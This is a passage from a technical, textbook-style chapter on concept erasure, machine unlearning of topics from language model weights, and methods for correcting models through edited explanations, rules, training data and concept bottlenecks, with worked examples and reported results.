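Dropping a term from the explanatory model leaves the inscrutable model unchanged, as the newsgroup example showed, and can hide what the inscrutable model does. A designer can instead erase the concept from the inscrutable model's activations so that later layers can't use it. This changes the inscrutable model, often by more than the user asked for.

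### When another term takes over the weight

Suppose an inscrutable model outputs $x_1+x_2$. Each feature has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A linear explanation with both terms is exact. If the designer drops $x_2$, the best remaining formula is $bx_1$, with

$$b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_1+x_2,\;x_1)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_1)}=1+0.8=1.8 .$$

The model's output has a variance of $1+1+2\times0.8=3.6$, and the formula's output has a variance of $1.8^2=3.24$, so the explanation still accounts for 90% of the variance. But it attributes the influence of $x_2$ to $x_1$. For an input with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, the model returns 0 and the explanation returns 1.8. A user relying on the explanation would expect the output to rise by 1.8 when $x_1$ alone rises by 1, but it rises by only 1.

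Omitting the feature barely lowers fidelity on ordinary inputs, because the two features usually vary together there. If the designer generates inputs in which they vary independently, even the best formula in $x_1$ accounts for only 50% of the variance. LIME's random deletions also break up correlations, which is why dropping "Posting" noticeably lowered fidelity in the newsgroup example.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still omit the feature the model uses. Their example has two features that are always equal, so a rule about one gives the same answers as a rule about the other. They also cover less extreme cases. Suppose that:

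- the best readable explanation disagrees with the model on 1% of cases;
- the best complex model that avoids the objectionable features disagrees with the original on 2%;
- a readable explanation of that second model loses another 1% when it has to avoid those features too.

Then some readable explanation without the objectionable features disagrees with the original model on at most $1+2\times2+1=6\%$ of cases. In the paper's user study, law students were far more willing to trust a deliberately objectionable bail model when its explanation left out the features they objected to, although the explanation's fidelity was nearly the same.

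### When a designer may drop a term

A designer can safely drop a term as redundant if the output doesn't change when that term alone varies. Near-duplicates, such as the three kinds of sea that ACE listed separately, can share one term if its label covers them all.

A designer might also remove a term that users don't understand, since Weld and Bansal point out that users can't ask meaningful "what if" questions about it. But the model may depend on that term, so the designer should look for a clearer one first. If there isn't one, the designer should remove the term and tell users that the weight on $x_1$ includes the effect of features that usually accompany $x_1$. Weld and Bansal also cite psychological research on which details to keep, such as those that distinguish the actual outcome from the alternative the user has in mind.

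Dropping a term from an explanation hides information when the model's output depends on that term and the user would want to know this. This is especially true of terms that users find objectionable.

### Projecting a direction out of the activations

To erase a concept from an activation $a$, the designer can start with a vector $v$ of length 1 that stands for the concept. The aim is to find the nearest activation $a'$ that scores zero along $v$. The shortest way there runs along $v$ itself, so $a'=a-tv$ for some number $t$. Then $v\cdot a'=v\cdot a-t$, which is zero when $t=v\cdot a$. This gives the projection

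$$a'=a-(v\cdot a)\,v=(I-vv^{\top})\,a .$$

For $a=(2,1)$ and $v=(0.6,0.8)$, the score is $2\times0.6+1\times0.8=2$, so

$$a'=(2,1)-2\,(0.6,0.8)=(0.8,-0.6).$$

The new score is $0.48-0.48=0$. Every other activation also scores 0 after projection, so a classifier that relied on $v$ now gives the same answer for all of them. If the next layer multiplies activations by a weight matrix $M$, the designer can replace $M$ with $M(I-vv^{\top})$ once instead of altering every activation. The same operation can also correct a classifier.

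Another classifier may still detect the concept after projection. In the earlier lighting example, where stripes raise only the first of two numbers, the best classifier was right 80% of the time, and its direction was about $(0.78,-0.62)$. Projecting out that direction leaves the average striped and unstriped activations 0.62 apart along the one remaining direction. A new classifier trained on what is left is right 59% of the time.

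### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat the projection until linear classifiers fail:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project all activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations and project again.
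4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Combine all the projections into one matrix and apply it to every new activation.

For a yes-or-no concept, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word embeddings. At first, a linear classifier could distinguish without error between words associated with men and words associated with women. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

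The learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions that people had defined with pairs such as "woman" and "man". A user who tries to remove a concept by naming obvious examples may therefore leave most of it in place.

Removing a concept lowers accuracy more when the concept is closely tied to the task. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a classifier to judge the sentiment of tweets and removed information about the writer's race. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones came from one group, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

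### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows when such a loop is unnecessary. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear predictor's average score over a group equals its score on the group's average activation. If the two groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and for any convex loss (a standard family of error measures), guessing that average every time does at least as well as using the varying scores.

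One projection is therefore enough for a yes-or-no concept, provided it removes the difference between the two averages. In the stripes example that difference is $(1,0)$, and the number left after removing it has the same average in both groups. Removing the classifier's direction failed because that direction was different. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that one such projection removed gender from word embeddings about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and disturbed the relations between other words less.

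LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the averages with the smallest possible edit. It works in three steps:

1. Whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction and their numbers are uncorrelated.
2. Project out the difference between the averages.
3. Reverse the whitening.

As a formula,

$$r(a)=a-W^{+}PW\,(a-\bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation, $W$ does the whitening, $W^{+}$ reverses it, and $P$ keeps only the part along the whitened difference.

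Suppose the striped and unstriped groups are equally large and the overall average activation is zero. Plain projection sets the first number to 0 for every photograph, with an average squared change of 1.25. LEACE replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.8 times the second number, and the average squared change is 0.61. This removes the stripes from the first number but keeps much of the information about lighting. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that plain projection and LEACE are the same when the activations average zero and are white.

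For a concept with k categories, LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions. It removed 17 dimensions for 18 parts of speech in BERT, while twenty rounds of iterative projection removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information.

### Results on biographies

Both methods have been tested on the same task, predicting a person's profession from a short biography using BERT's activations after removing gender. The gap in the table is a single number that combines the differences, in each of 28 professions, between the shares of women and men whose profession the classifier gets right.

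| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative projection | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% | 77.3% | 0.198 | 0.084 |
| LEACE, then retraining the profession classifier | 79.3% | 78.1% | 0.198 | 0.158 |

Retraining on the erased activations brought back most of the gap, so a designer has to repeat the fairness test after every retraining. The gap probably returned because LEACE equalises the averages for women and men over all biographies, while the two groups can still differ within a profession. To avoid this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round's classifier on the biographies of a single, randomly chosen profession. That may be why their gap is smaller than LEACE's after retraining, though their method loses more accuracy.

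### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers only linear predictors. In the earlier example, the striped and unstriped averages already match if narrow and wide stripes are equally common, so LEACE changes nothing. The later layers of a neural network can still detect every striped photograph.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much of a concept survives erasure in photographs of celebrities, using four image networks and 85 pairs of attributes. On the photographs used to compute the erasure, a linear classifier had an AUC of exactly 0.5. The formula guarantees that result, so a designer who tests only on those photographs learns nothing. On new photographs, linear classifiers reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

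Some methods also try to stop nonlinear predictors from recovering the concept. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier in the iterative loop with a neural network and uses the network's gradients to decide how to move each activation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains separate erasers for BERT and GPT-2 at different strengths, since stronger erasure can reduce accuracy on the main task. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

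### What erasure takes away with the concept

In the model $x_1+x_2$, setting $x_2$ to zero leaves an output of $x_1$, which still has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$. To remove all linear information about $x_2$, LEACE also subtracts $0.8x_2$ from $x_1$. The output becomes $x_1-0.8x_2$, with a variance of 0.36, a tenth of the original 3.6. A user who objects to $x_2$ therefore has to choose between stopping the model from using it directly and removing all information about it, which can remove most of what the model has learned.

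He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the concept is associated with the task. In their study of chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to erase is the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A perfect linear score, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 in the first group and 0.11 in the second, but LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. After erasure, the score must either lose its connection with the diagnosis or differ between patients with the same diagnosis depending on whether they have a tube, in which case it still reveals the tube.

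Their remedy is to equalise the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. Here are the AUCs for activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays:

| What a classifier predicts | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
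| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Erasing the tube concept within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy and hid the tube about as well as LEACE did, though neither method hid it well. Erasing this way requires enough examples of every combination of tube and diagnosis, but only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

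*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a condition to LEACE that keeps the activations' covariance with the task label unchanged. When He and colleagues retrained a linear classifier on the X-rays, the added condition made almost no difference.

### Erasure as a test of what a language model uses

Comparing a model's output before and after erasure indicates how much it relies on a concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, working from first to last because a change in one layer alters the activations in all later ones. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older linear method raised it to 3.24, so the estimated importance of a concept depends heavily on the erasure method.

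Even LEACE may damage a model beyond removing the concept. When it was used to remove parts of speech from Pythia 6.9B, the model's error reached 3.57 bits, compared with 2.66 for a predictor that uses only how common each token is. Losing parts of speech alone should not make a model worse than that predictor.

The test also requires a clear definition of what it means for a concept to be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026) uses LEACE to estimate the effect of medical symptoms, which a patient can lack. It does not use LEACE for gender or occupation, where removing one value leaves no obvious neutral state.

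### Erasing a topic from a language model's weights

Recent work on language models tries to erase knowledge of a whole topic, such as Harry Potter, by changing the weights permanently. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, argue that earlier methods fail partly because they leave the token embeddings alone. Their addition, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share and selects the features found mainly in tokens from texts about the topic. It then subtracts those features:

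$$e_t\leftarrow e_t-\delta\sum_{i\in F}Y_{i,t}\,z_i ,$$

where $e_t$ is a token's embedding, $F$ is the set of selected features, $z_i$ is one feature, $Y_{i,t}$ is its amount in the token, and $\delta$ sets the strength. If the embedding of "Hogwarts" contained two units of a Harry Potter feature and one of a school feature, an edit with $\delta=1$ would leave the school feature.

The tests covered 18 topics. The table gives the share of questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly, alone or with CRISP, an earlier method that fine-tunes the model to suppress features active on the topic. Guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions.

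| Method | Topic, multiple choice | Topic, open questions | Related topics, multiple choice | Related topics, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER alone | 45.8% | 35.8% | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| CRISP alone | 36.9% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 43.4% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 10.8% | 79.2% | 56.0% |

With CRISP alone, the model could hardly answer open questions about the erased topic but still recognised some correct answers in a list. Adding EMBER brought recognition close to chance and did less damage to related topics, though the model answered more of the open questions about the erased topic. The side effects were still considerable. By comparison, adding only random noise to the same embeddings gave 90.6% accuracy on related multiple-choice questions.

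Suslik and colleagues then fine-tuned the erased Llama models on a few paragraphs about the topic. Accuracy on the topic rose back to 70–76% in models erased with earlier methods, and to 35% in those erased with EMBER and a matching edit to other layers. A designer who needs to remove a topic should run this relearning test, because a model can fail every question about the topic and still recover most of the answers after fine-tuning on a few paragraphs.

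## Why an edited explanation does not determine a new model, and corrections made through outputs or training data

Erasing a concept changes the inscrutable model directly. Weld and Bansal instead had in mind a procedure in which the user edits the explanation and a program finds a model that matches it. This is difficult because many models match the same edited explanation.

### Many models fit one edited explanation

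Suppose an inscrutable model computes $f=x_1+x_2$. A linear explanation describes it at the point (1, 0), where its output is 1 and rises at a rate of 1 with each feature. The user thinks that $x_2$ shouldn't matter and sets its weight to zero. A new model fits the edited explanation if it also returns 1 at (1, 0), and if its output there rises at a rate of 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. Three very different models do this:

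| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Rate of change with $x_2$ at (1, 0) | Output at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ (original) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2^2$ | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| $x_1+x_2\,(1-e^{-x_2^2})$ | 1 | 0 | 2.96 |

To choose between them, the designer needs a rule about what else should change or stay the same. If $x_2$ must never matter, the right model is $x_1$. If outputs far from the edited point should stay roughly the same, the last model is better. Hardly anyone would want $x_1+x_2^2$, but a training procedure that only matches the edited explanation could still produce it.

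More edits narrow the choice of model. For example, if the user also sets the weight of $x_2$ to zero in an explanation at (1, 2), the edit excludes $x_1+x_2^2$, whose slope in $x_2$ is 4 at that point. But a finite number of such edits always leaves more than one possible model.

Weld and Bansal therefore conjecture that the problem can be solved only in special cases, such as for particular classes of model or particular ways of turning the model's inputs into the explanation's terms.

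### Explanatory debugging

The easiest case is a model whose explanation shows its actual weights. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes a method in which the system explains each prediction and the user explains corrections back. The prototype, EluciDebug, sorts emails with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. It shows which words affected a prediction and by how much, and the user can change those weights or add words that the classifier wasn't using.

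For example, suppose work and personal emails are equally common. The name "Anna" appears six times as often in work emails as in personal ones, and "baseball" appears twice as often in personal emails. If a message contains both words and no other informative ones, the odds that it is about work are 6 to 2, or 75%. The user knows that Anna is also a friend and sets the weight of her name to zero. The odds become 1 to 2, or 33%, and the message moves to the personal folder. The edit also affects Anna's other messages. One that contains "invoice", a word five times as common in work emails, falls from 97% to 83% but stays in the work folder.

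In an experiment, Kulesza and colleagues found that explanatory debugging increased people's understanding of the system by 52%. Participants corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system. These results suggest that people can give this kind of feedback well, but as with the additive pneumonia model, they were editing the model's own weights.

Kulesza and colleagues also set out principles for such systems, including that users should be able to reverse their changes easily, that the system should always act on feedback, and that users should see what effect their feedback had. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, reviewed later methods, many for more complex models, and found no general method that satisfies all the principles.

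### Rules on top of the model's predictions

A designer can also leave the inscrutable model alone and correct its outputs. Daly, Mattetti and colleagues (2021), in *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations*, do this with an overlay, a layer of software that applies the user's edited rules. In their example, a bank's model approves loans for people over 30 who earn more than 50,000 and have a master's degree. The bank then lowers the age limit to 26. The overlay works like this:

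1. An algorithm fits a short set of if-then rules to the model's predictions, and these rules serve as the explanation.
2. The user edits a rule, here by changing "age over 30" to "age over 26".
3. The overlay stores the old rule, the new rule and an instruction for moving cases across the gap between them, such as "if the applicant is 27 to 30, change the age to 31".
4. When a new applicant arrives, the model makes a prediction, and the overlay looks for stored edits whose old or new rule covers the applicant.
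5. If the prediction disagrees with the edited rule, the overlay applies the instruction and runs the model again on the altered application.
6. The soft version of the overlay returns this second prediction. The hard version returns the edited rule's answer, whatever the model predicts.

Suppose an applicant is 28, earns 60,000 and has a master's degree, and the model rejects her. The overlay resubmits her application with an age of 31. If the model approves it, her age was the obstacle, and she gets the loan. If she also has large debts, the model may reject her even at 31. In that case, the soft version rejects her, while the hard version approves her because the rule doesn't mention debts. The hard version would also approve a 45-year-old with large debts, although the user only meant to change the age limit.

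The soft version thus has its own rule that everything the model uses apart from the edited condition should stay the same.

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four standard datasets, with logistic regression as the underlying model. They simulated the user's edits with rules learned from the full dataset. They ran three experiments, repeating each 50 times:

- They retrained the model each time another fifth of the data arrived. Between retrainings, the soft overlay improved on the model's accuracy. It usually did better than the hard overlay as well, except on tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules determine the answer.
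- They trained the overlay's model on the first fifth of the data only and compared the soft overlay with a model that they kept retraining. On banknotes, the missing data made little difference. On tic-tac-toe, the retrained model overtook the overlay after its first retraining.
- They trained the overlay's model on only 2% of the data and compared the overlay with active learning, in which a person labels the cases the model is least sure about and the model learns from them. After each batch of ten cases, active learning retrained its model, while the overlay received corrected rules. Active learning soon overtook the soft overlay, but the hard overlay soon overtook active learning.

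The hard overlay's success in the last experiment is weak evidence about how it would perform with real users, because the simulated user's rules summarised the whole dataset, including the test cases, while active learning received at most 200 extra labels.

The soft overlay did badly there because it can only move a case across a boundary that the model already has. If a user adds the condition "works in sales" and the model ignores occupation, changing an applicant's occupation does not change the prediction. Daly and colleagues therefore recommend the overlay for adjusting existing rules, for example by changing an age threshold. They suggest that the model may need retraining when the soft and hard versions begin to disagree often.

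### FROTE

FROTE, a method that several of the same researchers developed, converts edited rules into training data. Alkan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *FROTE*, point out that an overlay becomes hard to maintain as patches accumulate, and that it can slow down predictions. They also state explicitly what should stay the same. For a single rule that covers the set of cases $R$, their method tries to minimise

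$$\Pr(x\in R)\;\mathbb E\bigl[L_1(\hat f(x),y_R)\mid x\in R\bigr]+\Pr(x\notin R)\;\mathbb E\bigl[L_2(\hat f(x),y)\mid x\notin R\bigr],$$

where $\hat f$ is the retrained model, $y_R$ is the rule's label, $y$ is the ordinary label, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure errors. The first term penalises disagreement with the rule where it applies, and the second penalises mistakes everywhere else. The second term compares the new model with the correct labels, not with the old model's outputs. Individual predictions outside the rule can therefore change, provided that overall performance there doesn't suffer.

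The procedure is:

1. If the owner of the data allows it, relabel or remove training cases that contradict the rule.
2. Collect the training cases that the rule covers. If there are fewer than six, drop as few of the rule's conditions as possible until there are enough.
3. Create synthetic cases by picking a collected case and one of its five nearest neighbours, and choosing values between theirs. Make sure the new case satisfies the full rule, and give it the rule's label.
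4. Retrain the model with the new cases. Keep them if the objective improves, and otherwise discard them.
5. Repeat until the retraining limit or the limit on new cases is reached. In the experiments, these were 200 retrainings and half the size of the original dataset.

For the new loan policy, FROTE could combine an applicant aged 27 who earns 60,000 with one aged 29 who earns 80,000 to create a synthetic applicant aged 28 who earns 70,000, with the label "approve". An expert who is unsure of a rule can give it a probability, and FROTE then assigns the rule's label to only that share of the synthetic cases.

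Alkan and colleagues tested FROTE on eight datasets with three kinds of model. They made the rules by randomly altering ones that described the model, for example by changing "at most" to "at least". Adding synthetic cases worked better than relabelling alone, especially when the training data contained no cases that the rule covered. With logistic regression on wine data, agreement with the rules rose by about 35 percentage points, while the F1 score on cases outside the rules fell by about 0.02. With a random forest on the same data, agreement rose by only 2 points.

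They also compared FROTE with the overlay, using a random forest as the underlying model. The table shows how much each method changed a score that combines agreement with the rules where they apply and the F1 score elsewhere.

| Data | Soft overlay | Hard overlay | FROTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | +0.001 | −0.215 | +0.041 |
| Mushrooms | +0.001 | −0.153 | +0.009 |
| Adult incomes | +0.114 | −0.121 | +0.036 |

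FROTE came first in eight of the nine combinations of data and model. The exception was the random forest on the income data, where the soft overlay clearly won, although Alkan and colleagues claim that FROTE does better on every dataset.

The hard overlay often follows the rules well but reduces performance on cases outside them. On the mushroom data, it raised agreement with the rules by about 20 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 for FROTE, but lowered the F1 score outside the rules by about 0.17. This is probably because it gives the opposite label to every case that fits the old rule but not the new one. No one gets the opposite label if the user changes "over 30" to "over 26", but everyone over 30 does if the user changes it to "under 30".

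The comparison shows how the overlay degrades when rules differ from the model, but these random alterations are probably harsher than most edits a loan officer would make. Neither the overlay nor FROTE has been tested here with people editing the rules.

### CAIPI

Many users can say that a feature is irrelevant without being able to write a rule. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, built a method called CAIPI for such corrections:

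1. The program picks an unlabelled example that would be informative, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. It shows the user the model's prediction and a LIME explanation.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the user supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation lists something irrelevant, the user marks it.
4. For each marked item, the program makes one or more copies of the example in which only that item differs. It may fill the item with random values or take a replacement from another example of the same class.
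5. The copies keep the original label and join the training data, and the program retrains the model.

When a classifier recognises a wolf by the snow, the user can mark the snow, and the program then adds copies of the photograph with other backgrounds, all labelled "wolf". In the example with two features, marking $x_2$ at (1, 0) could add a copy at (1, 2) with the same output, 1. This copy contradicts both the original model, which returns 3 there, and $x_1+x_2^2$, which returns 5. The copies therefore supply the missing rule, at least for the values of $x_2$ they include.

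Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothes in ten classes. They put a grey patch in a corner of every picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the class, and in the test pictures it was random. A neural network trained on these pictures was 48% accurate on the test set. Adding one copy of every training picture with a random patch raised accuracy to 82%. With more copies, accuracy exceeded the 85% achieved by a rival method that penalises the network for sensitivity to the patch.

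This is a large improvement, but it required a correction for every training picture. The corrections were also simulated and never missed the patch, whereas a person might check only a few hundred pictures and overlook some patches.

Copies help only if the model can learn to predict without the marked feature. In another test, two rules about pixel colours always gave the same answer, so the labels could not distinguish them. The simulated user's corrections favoured one rule. A support vector machine with the usual penalty on squared weights hardly changed, because it can spread its weights over both rules. One with a penalty on absolute weights, which pushes small weights to zero, moved clearly towards the favoured rule.

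When Teso and Kersting applied CAIPI to the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the corrections also improved explanations for test posts that no one had corrected. The user was simulated and relied on an automatic procedure to decide which words were relevant.

The researchers also ran a study of people's trust in a model. Seventeen students watched a system learn to classify tiny black-and-white images. Without explanations, 6 believed it had learned the right rule. When explanations showed it settling on that rule, 11 believed so, and when they showed it relying on the wrong pixels, only 2 did, although the predictions were the same each time. The students could use explanations to spot a model that was right for the wrong reasons, but none of them tried to correct it.

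### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Some faults in a model are hard to mark on an explanation. Biologists classify follicles in ovary tissue as "primordial" or "growing" by their layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and a network may learn to classify them by size instead. A heat map can highlight the follicle but can't show that the network is relying on its size.

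Counterfactual knowledge distillation shows the user altered images instead. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method, and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, extended it. (A Clever Hans model gives right answers by using an irrelevant clue, like the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's movements.) The method works as follows:

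1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its own.
2. With an image-generating network, alter the image until the classifier gives it the chosen class. The result is a counterfactual.
3. Show both images to a teacher, who decides whether the feature that really defines the class has changed.
4. If it has not, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

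Given a primordial follicle, the generator might change only its size, making it larger, and the classifier would then classify it as "growing". The teacher sees that there is no new layer of cells, so the larger follicle is added to the training data as "primordial". The teacher needs to know what a growing follicle looks like, but doesn't need to know in advance that size is a confounder.

Validation accuracy can't show when to stop, because the validation images contain the same confounder. Bender and colleagues instead use feedback accuracy, the share of validation-image counterfactuals that the teacher accepts. If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 in the first round and 160 of 200 in a later one, feedback accuracy has risen from 15% to 80%, and the classifier now changes its answer mostly when the right feature changes.

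On the follicle images, average accuracy over the four combinations of class and size rose from 65.9% to 83.9%. In the researchers' comparison, the method ranked first on four of five datasets. It even worked on two datasets when every training image of a class had the confounder, because the generator can produce the missing combinations.

These results depend on the image generator. On tissue samples that might contain cancer, the original classifier scored 55.3%. With three older generators, the score stayed the same or fell to as low as 48.4%. The newest generator raised it to 78.7%.

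They also depend on the teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the artificial confounder. A designer with a real problem would not have such a teacher. Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher only on simple pictures of squares, where the human's feedback clearly improved the classifier. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than chance, so the gain did not come from the extra images alone. The 2023 paper argues that the method tolerates wrong answers from a teacher about as well as ordinary training tolerates wrong labels.

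### Choosing between these methods

| Method | When the edit takes effect | What it needs | Which cases it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory debugging | Immediately | A model with weights that users can read | Every input with the edited word |
| Rule overlay | Immediately | Access to the model's predictions, and features that users understand | Cases that the old or new rule covers |
| FROTE | After repeated retraining | Training data and a rule | Any case, though the objective protects performance outside the rule |
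| CAIPI | After each retraining | Training data and a way to alter the marked item | Any case |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | After each round of generating images and retraining | Training images, a good generator and a teacher | Any case, including those affected by a confounder that nobody has named |

The overlay is the best choice when a new policy must take effect right away, or when a company offers the model only as an online service. It is also the easiest to reverse, because the designer can delete the stored rule. Alkan and colleagues see the overlay and FROTE as complementary, with the overlay serving as a short-term patch until the designer can build the change into the model.

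The overlay is of little use for photographs because its rules need features like age or income, and photographs come with no such feature for snow behind a wolf. CAIPI is suited to confounders that the user can point to and a program can replace. If the confounder is hard to point to, as size is, counterfactual knowledge distillation is a better fit, but Bender and colleagues concede that people can't practically judge thousands of image pairs.

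All the methods that retrain the model can change predictions the user never looked at. The designer should therefore run the old and new models on the same fresh cases and show the user a sample of those where the answer changed. In the example with two features, comparing outputs at (1, 2) would distinguish $x_1$ from $x_1+x_2^2$.

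## Models that compute their output from named concepts

When an explanation is separate from the model, editing the explanation does not determine the new model. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by turning each input into a score for every named concept and calculating its answer from those scores alone, so editing a concept also edits the model. The additive pneumonia model had the same advantage, but its terms came directly from a patient's records. A concept bottleneck model uses a neural network to compute the terms, which makes the design usable for photographs.

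### Training the two halves

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned this old idea into a simple method in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The designer takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to hold one number per concept, and trains the network so that those numbers match concept labels. The first part of the network, $g$, predicts the concepts from the input $x$, and the second part, $f$, predicts the answer from the concepts, so the output is $f(g(x))$. Every training example needs concept labels as well as the right answer.

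There are three ways to train the halves:

- Independent: train $g$ on the inputs and $f$ on the true concept labels.
- Sequential: train $g$ first, then train $f$ on the concepts that $g$ predicts.
- Joint: train both at once by minimising

$$\sum_i\Bigl[L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),y_i\bigr)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\bigl(g(x_i),c_i\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalises errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

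Koh and colleagues compared the three on 36,369 knee X-rays, graded for arthritis using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray figures below are root-mean-square errors, and the grades run from 0 to 3. For the ordinary network, the concept errors come from linear probes, the kind of classifier used to derive concept activation vectors.

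| Model | X-ray grade error | Wrong bird species | X-ray concept error | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but reduced it by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on the birds. The probes got nearly three times as many bird attributes wrong as the bottleneck models did. So a designer who knows in advance which concepts the experts use, and has someone to label them, does better to train with them than to look for them afterwards. Koh and colleagues add that even an accurate probe doesn't give a user a way to change the activation so that only that concept changes.

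### Correcting a concept for one case

If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is only an image artefact, she can set that concept to "absent", and $f$ recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy rose substantially only after they corrected several groups of attributes, partly because the program chose the groups at random.

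The bird results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the researchers had given all birds of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote.

How well corrections work also depends on how the model was trained. With all ten X-ray concepts corrected, the independent model had the lowest error, because its second half had learned from true concept values. A joint model with $\lambda=0.01$ got slightly worse when given the true concepts. Its training had prioritized predicting the grade, and its concept scores had drifted from their labels. A designer who expects users to make corrections should test their effect before release, because the accuracy of the grades and concepts doesn't show how well corrections will work.

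Naming the concepts can also make a model less dependent on backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the species wrong, and the joint bottleneck model got 48.2% wrong. Each attribute occurs in several species, and therefore on several backgrounds, which weakens its link with any one background. The bottleneck models still got about 7% of the attributes wrong, twice as many as on the original photographs, so the concept scores probably relied on the background too.

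Correcting a concept score affects only that image. The model will make the same mistake on the next X-ray with the same artefact unless the correction also changes its weights.

### Building a bottleneck from concept activation vectors

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a network that already exists, without concept labels for its training data:

1. Compute a concept activation vector $v_i$ for each concept, using 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without.
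2. Score each input on every concept by $s_i=(a\cdot v_i)/\lVert v_i\rVert^2$, where $a$ is the input's activation.
3. Train a linear classifier on the scores, with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.

If the network is CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, the vector for the word "stripes" can replace the one computed from pictures.

The result is a new classifier built on the old network's activations, and it loses accuracy if the concepts don't cover the task. To recover the loss, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual term, a second linear classifier $r(a)$ that uses the whole activation. They fit it last and leave the concept weights as they are, so the output becomes

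$$w\cdot s(a)+b+r(a).$$

| Data | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object (accuracy) | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
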